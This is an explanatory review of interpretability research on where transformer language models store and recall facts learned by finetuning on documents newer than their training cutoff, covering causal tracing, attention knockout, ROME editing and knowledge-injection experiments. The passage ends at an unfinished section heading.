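# Where language models recall facts learned by finetuning on documents newer than their training data

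## What it means to locate the recall of a fact

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers set its weights, the many numbers inside it, by training it on a large collection of documents. Every such collection stops at some date, called the model's training cutoff. If a user asks who co-stars in a film released a year after the cutoff, the model can only guess. Developers can fill this gap by finetuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of texts. If that set includes post-cutoff documents (texts about events, people or films that arose after the cutoff), the model may then give the right name.

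Between reading the question and producing the name, the finetuned model retrieves something that the pretrained model (the model before this finetuning) could not. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) consider three possibilities for where this happens. The model may add the fact while it processes the actor's name, so that every later step can use it, which is called enrichment. It may instead retrieve the fact only at the last token before the answer, through what they call the recall pathway. Or it may do both.

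Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) defines recall as generating the correct object from a prompt that supplies the subject and the relation. In Nief and colleagues' example prompt, "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", Brad Pitt is the subject, appearing together in a film is the relation, and the co-star is the missing object. The triple is a simplification, because running text often links two entities by several relations at once. For this reason, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who took their facts from Wikipedia pages in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a looser unit, a proposition about an ordered pair of entities.

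### From the prompt to the next word

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If, for simplicity, each word of the example is one token, the prompt has seven positions, with "Brad" at position 1 and "with" at position 7. The model looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding. The residual stream at that position is a vector that starts as this embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and information in it persists unless a later layer deletes it.

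Each layer is one block of the same form. In the notation of Nief and colleagues, with x for the residual stream at all positions,

$$\text{Block}(x) = x + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x))\,O + \text{FFN}\big(\text{Norm}(x + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x))\,O)\big)$$

Norm only rescales the vectors. Attn is attention, the one part of the block that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. At every position a head multiplies the vector there by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i:

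$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j\Big)\, O$$

Here d is the dimension of the query vector, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values, and the output projection, or O matrix, writes the result into the residual stream at i. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, while the value and O matrices determine what it copies and in what form it arrives.

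The feedforward network (FFN) transforms the vector at one position without access to any other. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain why many researchers treat this as a memory lookup. Each column of the first matrix detects a pattern in the vector. The better the vector matches that pattern, the more of the corresponding row of the second matrix the network adds to the stream.

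At "Pitt", the model can use only the first two words, since attention never reaches forward. A head can copy information about "Brad" to position 2, so that the vector there represents the whole name. A feedforward network can then add what the weights associate with the name: that he is an actor, some of his films, and, after finetuning, perhaps the new co-star. If enrichment happens, it happens at this position, before the words that reveal the question. Over the next four positions, the vectors come to represent a sentence about acting in a film. At "with", attention can copy information from the position of the name, and the feedforward networks can respond to the combination of actor and relation. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at position 7 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first token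 of the co-star's name should rank near the top.

Every component only adds to the stream, so the final scores are, normalisation aside, a sum of contributions from the heads, the feedforward networks and the original embedding. We can therefore ask which component supplied the name, but the search space is large. Gemma 2B, one of the four small models that Nief and colleagues test, has 18 layers, so processing a seven-token prompt takes 126 applications of a block. An early contribution can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing what later components do.

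### Storage, presence and use

A transformer block applies the same weights at every token position. The feedforward network of layer 17, for example, uses the same matrices on "Pitt" as on "with". A fact stored in those matrices therefore has a layer but no position, whereas its retrieval has both. "Where is the fact?" can mean where it is stored or where it is retrieved, and much confusion in this literature comes from answering one of these questions with evidence for the other.

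A fact that the pretrained model lacked must be stored in the difference between its weights and those of the finetuned copy, but this narrows the location very little when finetuning has changed every matrix. Theory doesn't single out one kind of matrix either. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a transformer with one attention layer and one feedforward network can reach perfect accuracy on an artificial recall task if the number of parameters in either part is roughly proportional to the number of facts. The transformer can store the facts in its value matrices or its feedforward network, or split them between the two. The proof doesn't establish where a large transformer learns to store facts, but it rules out any argument that they must be in the feedforward weights.

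Presence concerns the activations, the vectors a model produces during a particular run. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from those vectors. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models about 1,700 questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on the models' output probabilities did, with an average relative improvement of 40% (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

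Such answers are present in some sense, but the model does not use them. The converse mistake is to find a fact with a probe and conclude that the model's answer depends on what the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey a decade of probing work and urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network. Probes can recover linguistic properties that a model's task never required. Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes one method, which removes the property from the representation and measures what happens to the model's performance on its main task.

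A model's answers can also show that it stores a fact it sometimes fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model, given the original passage up to the missing name, completes the fact in at least one of two tasks. They count it as known only if the model answers all four of their questions about it, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts tested, yet frontier models fail to recall 25–33% of them unless they can first write out intermediate reasoning. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since a model needs to succeed at only one task to encode a fact but must answer all four questions to know it. Still, a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

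These distinctions matter to people who want to change a model's facts without retraining it, because they want to know which weights to alter. Causal tracing is a method that restores internal vectors to see which of them bring a fact back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing results are uncorrelated with how well weight edits insert a new fact, so a location that matters for recall in a given run is not necessarily a good place to edit.

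### Sufficient and necessary

Suppose the finetuned model has two routes to the co-star's name, enrichment at "Pitt" and the recall pathway at "with", and an experimenter can switch each one on or off. "Both happen" could then mean either that each route can produce the name alone or that the model needs both.

| Enrichment | Recall pathway | Answer if either route is enough | Answer if each needs the other |
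|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | wrong | wrong |
| on | off | right | wrong |
| off | on | right | wrong |
| on | on | right | right |

A part is sufficient if it alone restores the behaviour. To test this, the experimenter starts from the top row, where the model fails, and switches one route on. A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. To test this, the experimenter starts from the bottom row and switches one route off. In the third column, enrichment is sufficient because switching it on restores the answer, but it isn't necessary because the recall pathway still works when enrichment is off. The recall pathway is also sufficient but not necessary. In the last column, both routes are necessary and neither is sufficient.

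The example adapts one from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which describes it in terms of OR gates and AND gates and stresses that neither property implies the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states the general result for circuits, the sets of components that jointly produce a behaviour. Experiments that break components cannot recover a complete OR gate, and experiments that restore components cannot recover a complete AND gate. An experimenter who runs only one kind will miss some routes and have no sign of it.

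One remedy is to break both routes together. This is the case in the top row, where the answer fails in either arrangement. The pair is then necessary in the sense that the model needs at least one of the two routes. The stronger claim, that it needs each of them, does not follow. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) makes a related point about redundancy, that a component may affect the behaviour only once the main circuit is gone, even though it looks idle in the intact model.

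Real networks are less tidy than the table, since a route can supply only part of an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head fails, and cite work in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. In that case, a breaking experiment still shows that the original head matters, but it measures only about a third of the head's contribution. No single position produces a name by itself, so "sufficient" here means that a part is enough when the rest of the network is running in its untaught state. Nief and colleagues create that situation by weight grafting, in which they run the pretrained model with chosen weights replaced by those of its finetuned copy.

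### What counts as a correct answer

Both tests need a rule for deciding that the answer is right. The common one is top-k accuracy, the share of prompts for which the correct next token is among the model's k most probable. For N prompts with correct tokens o₁, …, o_N,

$$\text{Acc}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}(o_i) \le k\big]$$

where rank 1 is the most probable token, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With k = 1 the model must put the right token first.

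Nief and colleagues mostly use k = 5. A name can begin with several different tokens ("R", "Rob", "Robert"), and a model that mixes pretrained and finetuned weights often puts its probability on common words such as "the". The prompt is also open-ended, so a model can complete it truthfully by naming one of a real actor's actual co-stars and still be marked wrong.

The looser standard, top-5 accuracy, can count a fact as recalled even when the model would rarely produce it. In one output from Nief and colleagues, a Gemma model with finetuned weights at the actor's name only gives the target token "Robert" a probability of 0.016. The token ranks fourth, behind "a" at 0.365, "an" at 0.151 and "the" at 0.091, so it counts as a success, although sampling from the model would produce "Robert" only about once in sixty tries. The measure also depends only on the first token, so a common first name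 can score by luck, and a score means little without the pretrained model's score on the same prompts. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that top-k accuracy also misses knowledge that never affects the next token, which is the kind that Gekhman and colleagues found with their probe.

### Why experimenters invent films

If a fact is real, it may already have appeared in the model's pretraining data, in which case a correct answer reveals nothing about finetuning. Using invented facts avoids most of this problem. Nief and colleagues generate film titles by computer, assign casts to them, and insert both into fixed sentence patterns to produce templated data. In one training example, the question is who appears with Tom Cruise in *Difficult Pair*, and the answer is Josh Hartnett. No such film exists, so the pretraining data cannot have described it. The experimenters also know every sentence in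 the finetuning data that contains both actors' names, how often the names appear together, and which comes first. The order matters because models that learn a relation in one direction often fail to produce it in the other, which is called the reversal curse.

The same control makes the results hard to generalize to natural text. In templated data, the co-star's name follows one of a few phrases, and the test prompt closely resembles some of them. A model could learn to retrieve the name at the last token because training on the templates taught it to predict a name in that position. In natural text such as a Wikipedia article, the opening sentence may introduce the lead actor, and the co-star may appear two paragraphs later by surname alone, never in the same clause as the lead. Calderon and colleagues chose natural documents because facts in them appear indirectly, in relations that depend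 on the surrounding context.

Natural text, however, brings back the problem that a model may have seen the facts before finetuning, and choosing documents newer than its training data solves this only in part. Newspapers report a film's cast long before the premiere, so the training data may include reports about a film released after the cutoff. Nief and colleagues give this caution about their own test, which used Wikipedia articles about films that came out after the model's release.

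## Interventions on activations in pretrained models

The methods for locating recall come mainly from two papers, published in 2022 and 2023, about facts that models learned in pretraining. In each, the experimenters run a model on a prompt it answers correctly, alter some of its internal vectors, and measure how much the probability of the right answer changes. One way to alter a vector is activation patching, which replaces it with the corresponding vector from another run.

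### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly. They ran the model on each statement in three ways.

In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the experimenters record the vector at every token position after every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. This removes much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, so "Seattle" becomes less probable. The restored run uses the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenters put the clean vector back at one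 position i and one layer l, then let the rest of the computation run without further interference.

Write P(o) for the probability of the correct object in the clean run and P\*(o) for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one vector are then

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE}(i,l) = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

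where the first term of the indirect effect is the probability in the restored run. On average the noise lowered the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points after rounding. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Meng and colleagues call this the early site. They also found a late site at the last token of the prompt, which surprised nobody, because restoring the final vector there restores the answer by construction.

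At the early site, restoring feedforward outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten adjacent layers at once, because restoring one layer had a negligible effect. The feedforward peak "at layer 17" therefore refers to restoring layers 13 to 22.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the middle feedforward networks contribute to recall or whether information only passes through their layers. They restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while freezing the feedforward outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, whereas restoring vectors from higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. They concluded that feedforward networks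 in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it, which attention in higher layers copies to the end of the prompt.

This freezing test is better evidence than the peak. Noise is added only to the subject, and the subject's last token is the first position with access to the whole name, so a clean vector there is bound to carry much of the information the noise destroyed. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a successful restoration identifies a cross-section of the circuit. All the information needed for the answer passes through this cross-section, but it may have originated well before that point.

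The sharpness of the peak also depends on the measure. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patch effects mostly add up in logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities, and probability plots exaggerate differences near a threshold. Suppose only two answers compete, and the right one trails by 6 logits in the corrupted run. A patch that adds 3 logits raises its probability from 0.2% to about 5%, while a patch that adds 6 raises it to 50%. The second effect is twice as large as the first in logits but about eleven times as large in probability.

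Later researchers also changed how they corrupted the prompt. Noisy embeddings are unlike anything in ordinary text, so *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares adding noise with replacing the subject with another real one, using 145 pairs of prompts. Replacing the subject also provides a specific wrong answer, which lets researchers measure the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

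Studies using other models and methods have mostly found the same two sites. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both in four models, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It measures each indirect effect as the fraction of the noise-induced loss that the intervention repairs, so models that the noise damages more don't dominate the comparison. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same sites in all the language models it covers, using attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching.

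It is less settled which component matters most at the early site. In models based on Qwen, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* finds that early attention layers contribute more at the subject's last token than feedforward networks do. Meng and colleagues had already noticed a larger role for early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. In mixture-of-experts models, which split a feedforward network into many experts and use only a few for each token, identifying the right block can still leave the location of recall too imprecise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring such a block recovers the fact in two models. In Qwen3, part of the recovery comes from a single recurring expert, but in Mixtral it can be attributed only to the selected set of experts.

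The layer is the least reliable part of the result, because it can change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts, and gets layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. One fact is little evidence of how common this is, but it does show that an average peak over a thousand facts need not be the location of any particular fact.

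### Attention knockout

Causal tracing finds vectors that contain the information needed for the answer, but it doesn't show how that information reaches the last token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies this question with prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues compiled. It uses only the prompts each model answers correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for the larger GPT-J.

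Their main tool is attention knockout. For the last position N and a chosen earlier position j, they set the comparison between query and key to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the attention weight

$$a_{N,j} = 0$$

in every head. The last token can then copy nothing directly from position j. They block a window of neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and repeat this up the network.

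Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the drop occurring at earlier layers. So the last token receives the relation before it receives information about the subject. The method can miss routes because blocking doesn't affect information that had already moved between positions in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers together to reduce this problem, but a large drop is still easier to interpret than a small one.

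They then examined what information the subject's last token holds by the time later tokens attend to it. They multiplied the vector there by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final output, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the vector at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gives tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They also computed an attributes rate, the share of the 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, the rate is only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

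Geva and colleagues call this growth subject enrichment. To find its source, they set the outputs of either the attention or the feedforward sublayers to zero at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers. Removing early feedforward outputs cut the attributes rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. Like Meng and colleagues' results, these point to the feedforward sublayers, but they place much of the effect in lower layers.

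The last step is attribute extraction, which moves the requested attribute to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues projected each attention output at the last token onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction when its top token matched the model's final answer. Attention outputs did this in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for feedforward outputs at the same position. When they blocked attention to the subject, extraction by attention fell to 30.2%. Giving attention the subject's vectors from early layers, before enrichment had finished, reduced extraction by up to half.

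Just before attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000 out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so attention was not simply copying a top-ranked answer. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention head also encoded the mapping from subject to answer in its own weights. "Enrichment" in this experiment thus means that many related words become readable at the subject's token. This is a weaker claim than saying the requested fact is complete there and ready to be copied.

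Knockout tests necessity, at least in the intact model, whereas causal tracing tests sufficiency, so their agreement on the subject's last token matters. However, both methods are applied only to prompts that the model answers correctly, and a correct answer is counted as a recalled fact.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) separate these cases and apply causal tracing and attention knockout to each. Among the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly in CounterFact, the standard dataset, they flagged 510 as likely to rest on heuristics and 365 as being about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact.

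Saynova and colleagues build a separate dataset for each model, sorting predictions in three steps:

- If the prompt and prediction don't complete a fact at all, as in ordinary storytelling, the case is generic language modelling.
- If the prediction is of the right type, say a city, but isn't among the top three for at least five paraphrases of the question, it is guesswork.
- A confident prediction counts as a heuristic if a surface cue can explain it and the model cannot have memorised the fact. It counts as exact recall if it is correct, concerns a well-known subject and triggers none of the filters for such cues.

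The heuristic cases use invented names, so there is no fact to remember. Wikipedia page views provide an estimate of how well known a subject is.

| Case | Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL | Fall in probability when attention to the subject is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | clear peak in middle feedforward networks at the subject's last token | 80% |
| Heuristics | no decisive position | little or none |
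| Guesswork | late layers at the last token | 40% |
| Generic language modelling | late layers at the last token | 7% |

For exact recall, the 2022 result holds up, and the knockout effect is larger than the 60% that Geva and colleagues measured on unsorted prompts. But when Saynova and colleagues pooled 330 cases of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, the average again peaked at the subject, even though the heuristics and guesswork cases, two thirds of the pool, do not show that peak on their own. An average over correct answers can therefore look like evidence about how a model recalls facts even when the model produced most of those answers in some other way.

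Saynova and colleagues report that their filters for sorting the cases let some doubtful ones through, and that their results vary with how probable the prediction was. The exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL are rewordings of only 191 facts. Still, a small classifier given only the tracing results picked the correct one of the four cases 72–78% of the time, depending on the model, so the cases differ inside the network.

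For facts learned by finetuning, we can't tell from activity at the last token whether the model retrieved the fact or guessed a plausible name. Late computation at that token accompanies guessing in Saynova and colleagues' experiments, and the recall pathway, if it exists, operates there too. The problem is smaller with an invented cast, because an actor's name gives no hint of a randomly assigned co-star.

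### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was stored

Besides intervening on activations, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix. They argued that its success at the early site confirmed their account of how facts are stored.

ROME treats the second matrix W of a feedforward network as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k\* is the vector that reaches this matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The value v\* is a vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris, and an optimiser finds it by trial and correction. The edit is then

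$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where C summarises the keys found in ordinary text, and Λ is chosen so that the new matrix sends k\* exactly to v\* while disturbing other associations as little as possible. In GPT-2 XL the edits carried over to paraphrases best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to the peak of causal tracing.

That comparison uses averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* makes it separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knows. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, and facts are best edited where they are stored, then editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer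 alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

One objection to these correlations is that ROME achieved an average of more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The paper's other experiments partly address this objection. They include finetuning a layer instead of applying ROME, scoring the edits on paraphrases, and changing the task to erasing or strengthening a fact. Across the combinations of task and editing method, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points of explained variance. That maximum came from an artificial task in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer when its input contained the same noisy subject that causal tracing uses.

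ROME edits succeed at nearly every layer, which also undermines inferring where a fact is stored from where an edit works, because that inference requires edits at other layers to fail. The paper suggests that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

Wang and Veitch (2025) extend this point from facts to a behaviour in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier work had used probes to pick out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as the place where it represents truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually did little. The difference seemed to be good evidence for the location, but it often disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Both the random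 and the selected heads then nearly matched finetuning across the whole model. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probing results.

Wang and Veitch's result carries over to facts only to a limited extent, because truthfulness is a broad tendency that an edit may be able to strengthen from many places in a model, whereas a co-star's name is one specific item. But in ROME, as in their example, an optimiser supplies the content of the edit, and this is what undoes the inference. The search put "Paris" into the vector v\*, so when the edited model answers "Paris", this shows that later layers can use such a vector if it arrives at that position, but not that the original model kept "Seattle" in the same matrix.

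These results weaken editing as independent confirmation of causal tracing, but they don't refute tracing itself. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* concludes that tracing and editing address different questions, and Saynova and colleagues agree. If many layers can hold a fact, where a model stored its older facts is also a poor predictor of where finetuning will store a new one.

### What a patched vector carries

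Causal tracing compares two inputs under one set of weights. To find where a model recalls a finetuned fact, we instead need to compare two sets of weights on one prompt and determine which of the changed operations supplies the answer. Nief and colleagues explain that patching vectors between the pretrained and finetuned models doesn't isolate an operation, because a patch overwrites everything that had accumulated in the vector it replaces.

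Every component of Gemma 2B only adds to the residual stream, so the vector at one position after layer 16 is the sum of an embedding and 32 outputs, one from attention and one from the feedforward network in each layer. A patch replaces this whole sum, including any information that the model computed earlier at other positions and attention moved to this one.

Suppose a finetuned model completes "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" with the new co-star, but loses this answer when we replace the vector at "with" after layer 3 by the pretrained model's vector. The answer can disappear even if the first three layers at "with" did not supply the name, because the early vector there also helps determine the queries of later attention heads, and so what they copy. If enrichment had already placed the co-star at "Pitt", the patch may have spoiled the query that would have retrieved the name. If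 the recall pathway was at work, the patch may have stopped attention from copying the actor's identity, which the later feedforward networks need to produce the name.

A patch at layer 16 can't distinguish the two pathways, because the name would already have reached "with" in both. Under enrichment, the name would have been added at "Pitt", and attention would have copied it to "with" at, say, layer 12. Under the recall pathway, a feedforward network at "with" would have added the name at, say, layer 14. The pretrained vector doesn't contain the name, so the patch removes it and the answer fails in both cases. Patching in the opposite direction has the same problem, because a finetuned vector from layer 16 restores the answer in the pretrained model whichever pathway produced it.

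Nor is it enough to patch the output of a single component. Let f be a feedforward network and x the vector that reaches it, with subscripts for the pretrained and finetuned models. The difference that such a patch introduces is

$$f_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{ft}}) - f_{\text{pre}}(x_{\text{pre}}) = \big[f_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{ft}}) - f_{\text{pre}}(x_{\text{ft}})\big] + \big[f_{\text{pre}}(x_{\text{ft}}) - f_{\text{pre}}(x_{\text{pre}})\big]$$

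The first bracketed term comes from changes in the network's own matrices, and the second from changes in its input. If an earlier layer had already added information about the co-star to that input, the second term could be large even if finetuning had left this network unchanged.

Such patches are still useful for other questions. *Too Late to Recall* describes a patch from language models into the vision-language models built on them, which accept images as well as text. The early site is inactive in the vision-language models. To test whether recall would recover, the experimenters inserted the original models' early feedforward outputs at the entity's tokens. How those outputs had been produced didn't matter for this test.

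A narrower patch changes only one direction within a vector, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that the chosen direction can combine two unrelated ones. Suppose two runs have the values 1 and −1 along a direction d, which no later component reads, and both have the value zero along a direction e, which later components do read. Patching the second run along the diagonal between d and e to match the first run's value there changes the second run's vector from −d to e. This can change the output, although e played no part in either original run.

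To find the operation that added a finetuned fact, we would need to keep a component's input vector fixed and change only its weights.

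## What models recall after finetuning on documents newer than their training data

Researchers can find where a model recalls a new fact only if the model does recall it, and finetuning on a document often isn't enough for that. Several groups have measured how much models recall by finetuning them on documents they have not seen, asking questions about those documents, and counting the correct answers. The training usually works as in pretraining, with the model predicting each next token of the documents, so many of these papers call it continued pretraining. Most of the models are small by current standards, so their accuracies are a poor guide to what the largest models could reach. Their failures are more informative, because they show which questions can be used in experiments on where facts are recalled.

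### Events and films after the cutoff

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) built an early test from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training cutoffs of the three models they used. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions about each passage and picked the two most specific. After a manual check, they had 910 questions with four options each. They trained the models on the passages for at most five epochs (passes through the training data). To score a question, they appended each option to it and counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, without having the model generate text.

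| Model | Before finetuning | Finetuned on the articles | Finetuned with ten paraphrases of each passage | Not finetuned, retrieved passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the articles alone barely improved Mistral's accuracy and lowered Llama 2's below the 25% expected from random guessing. When the training text included GPT-4's paraphrases of the passages, all three models improved on their starting accuracy, and accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that a model learns a new fact only if the training text repeats it in many different ways. But each paraphrase also adds text about the same facts, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied wording from the effect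 of more text. Experiments with invented biographies control the wording more closely.

The first column of the table matters most for locating recall. It shows that all three models beat random guessing on events they could not have read about, which Ovadia and colleagues attribute partly to reasoning and older knowledge. By their definition, a model has some knowledge of a set of questions if it beats chance, so Mistral had some knowledge of these events before finetuning. If Mistral kept all its earlier correct answers after finetuning, only 10.7 of its final 58.8 points are new, or fewer than one correct answer in five. An experiment to locate recall that used all the correct answers would mostly study guesses the pretrained model could already make.

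The starting score is lower when the model has to write the answer itself. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) tested Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2. Before finetuning, the model scored 1.9 on films of 2024 and 1.7 on events of that year, on what appears to be the strictest of three measures. Twelve epochs on the documents raised these scores to 13.4 and 11.0, so almost all of the few correct answers after finetuning were new.

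### Low loss on a document and wrong answers about it

One might suspect that such models simply haven't trained long enough. The usual check is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a document d of T tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(d_t \mid d_{<t})\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the average training loss. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigns each token a probability of 1 given the tokens before it, so it can reproduce the document word for word.

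Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 until it reached that point. They used the opening sections of Wikipedia articles in the category "2023" and tested on 256 articles about films. Language models wrote roughly five questions per article, and an answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 9.5% of the questions correctly and the 70-billion-parameter model 17.2%. The smaller model reached 27.6% after ten epochs, and the larger reached 41.7% after five. Most of the questions were answerable, since the models scored 72.2% and 78.2% before training when the article was in the prompt.

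Jiang and colleagues call this gap the perplexity curse. With longer training, accuracy kept rising as perplexity approached 1. Among models that had already reached 1, those trained for more epochs or with larger learning rates usually did better, though they lost some older knowledge. The standard way to make a model's knowledge easier to elicit is to finetune it afterwards on questions and answers. Doing this with questions about other films of 2023 raised accuracy only to 30.3% and 46.4%.

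Their explanation begins with how articles spread facts across sentences. The article on *Oppenheimer* contains the words "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" in the middle of a paragraph, without naming the film. To predict "Jennifer", the model can use all the preceding text, including its exact wording. A user who asks who edited *Oppenheimer* supplies only the title and the role. The training objective doesn't force the model to connect the name with those two items in particular.

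A model that already knows what questions look like might store facts from a document in a more usable way. Jiang and colleagues tested this with pre-instruction-tuning, in which they trained models on other film articles together with questions about them, then on the 256 test articles. Accuracy rose to 45.4% for the smaller model and 62.7% for the larger. When training began with questions alone, the smaller model reached 48.1%. The last stage used the same test documents as plain continued pretraining, so the difference in accuracy must come from the state of the weights before that stage.

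Two alternative explanations found little support. One was that the standard method failed because the later training on questions made the model forget the test articles, but accuracy stayed at 30.2% when those articles were mixed back in. Giving extra weight to the answer tokens during document training didn't help either. The benefit also carried over to a new subject. A 7B model that had practised on questions about topics other than film scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% for the standard method under the same conditions.

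The evidence that training on questions before documents (pre-instruction-tuning) helps is weaker than the evidence for the gap between loss and answers. When all three repetitions of a question came before the three repetitions of its document, accuracy was 38.2%, compared with 27.2% in the reverse order. When the experimenters cycled through the data, the question-first order gave 45.9% and the document-first order 43.2%. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) also report in *Where is the answer?* that they could not reproduce the results of pre-instruction-tuning, probably because of different training settings.

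### A fact's position in its document

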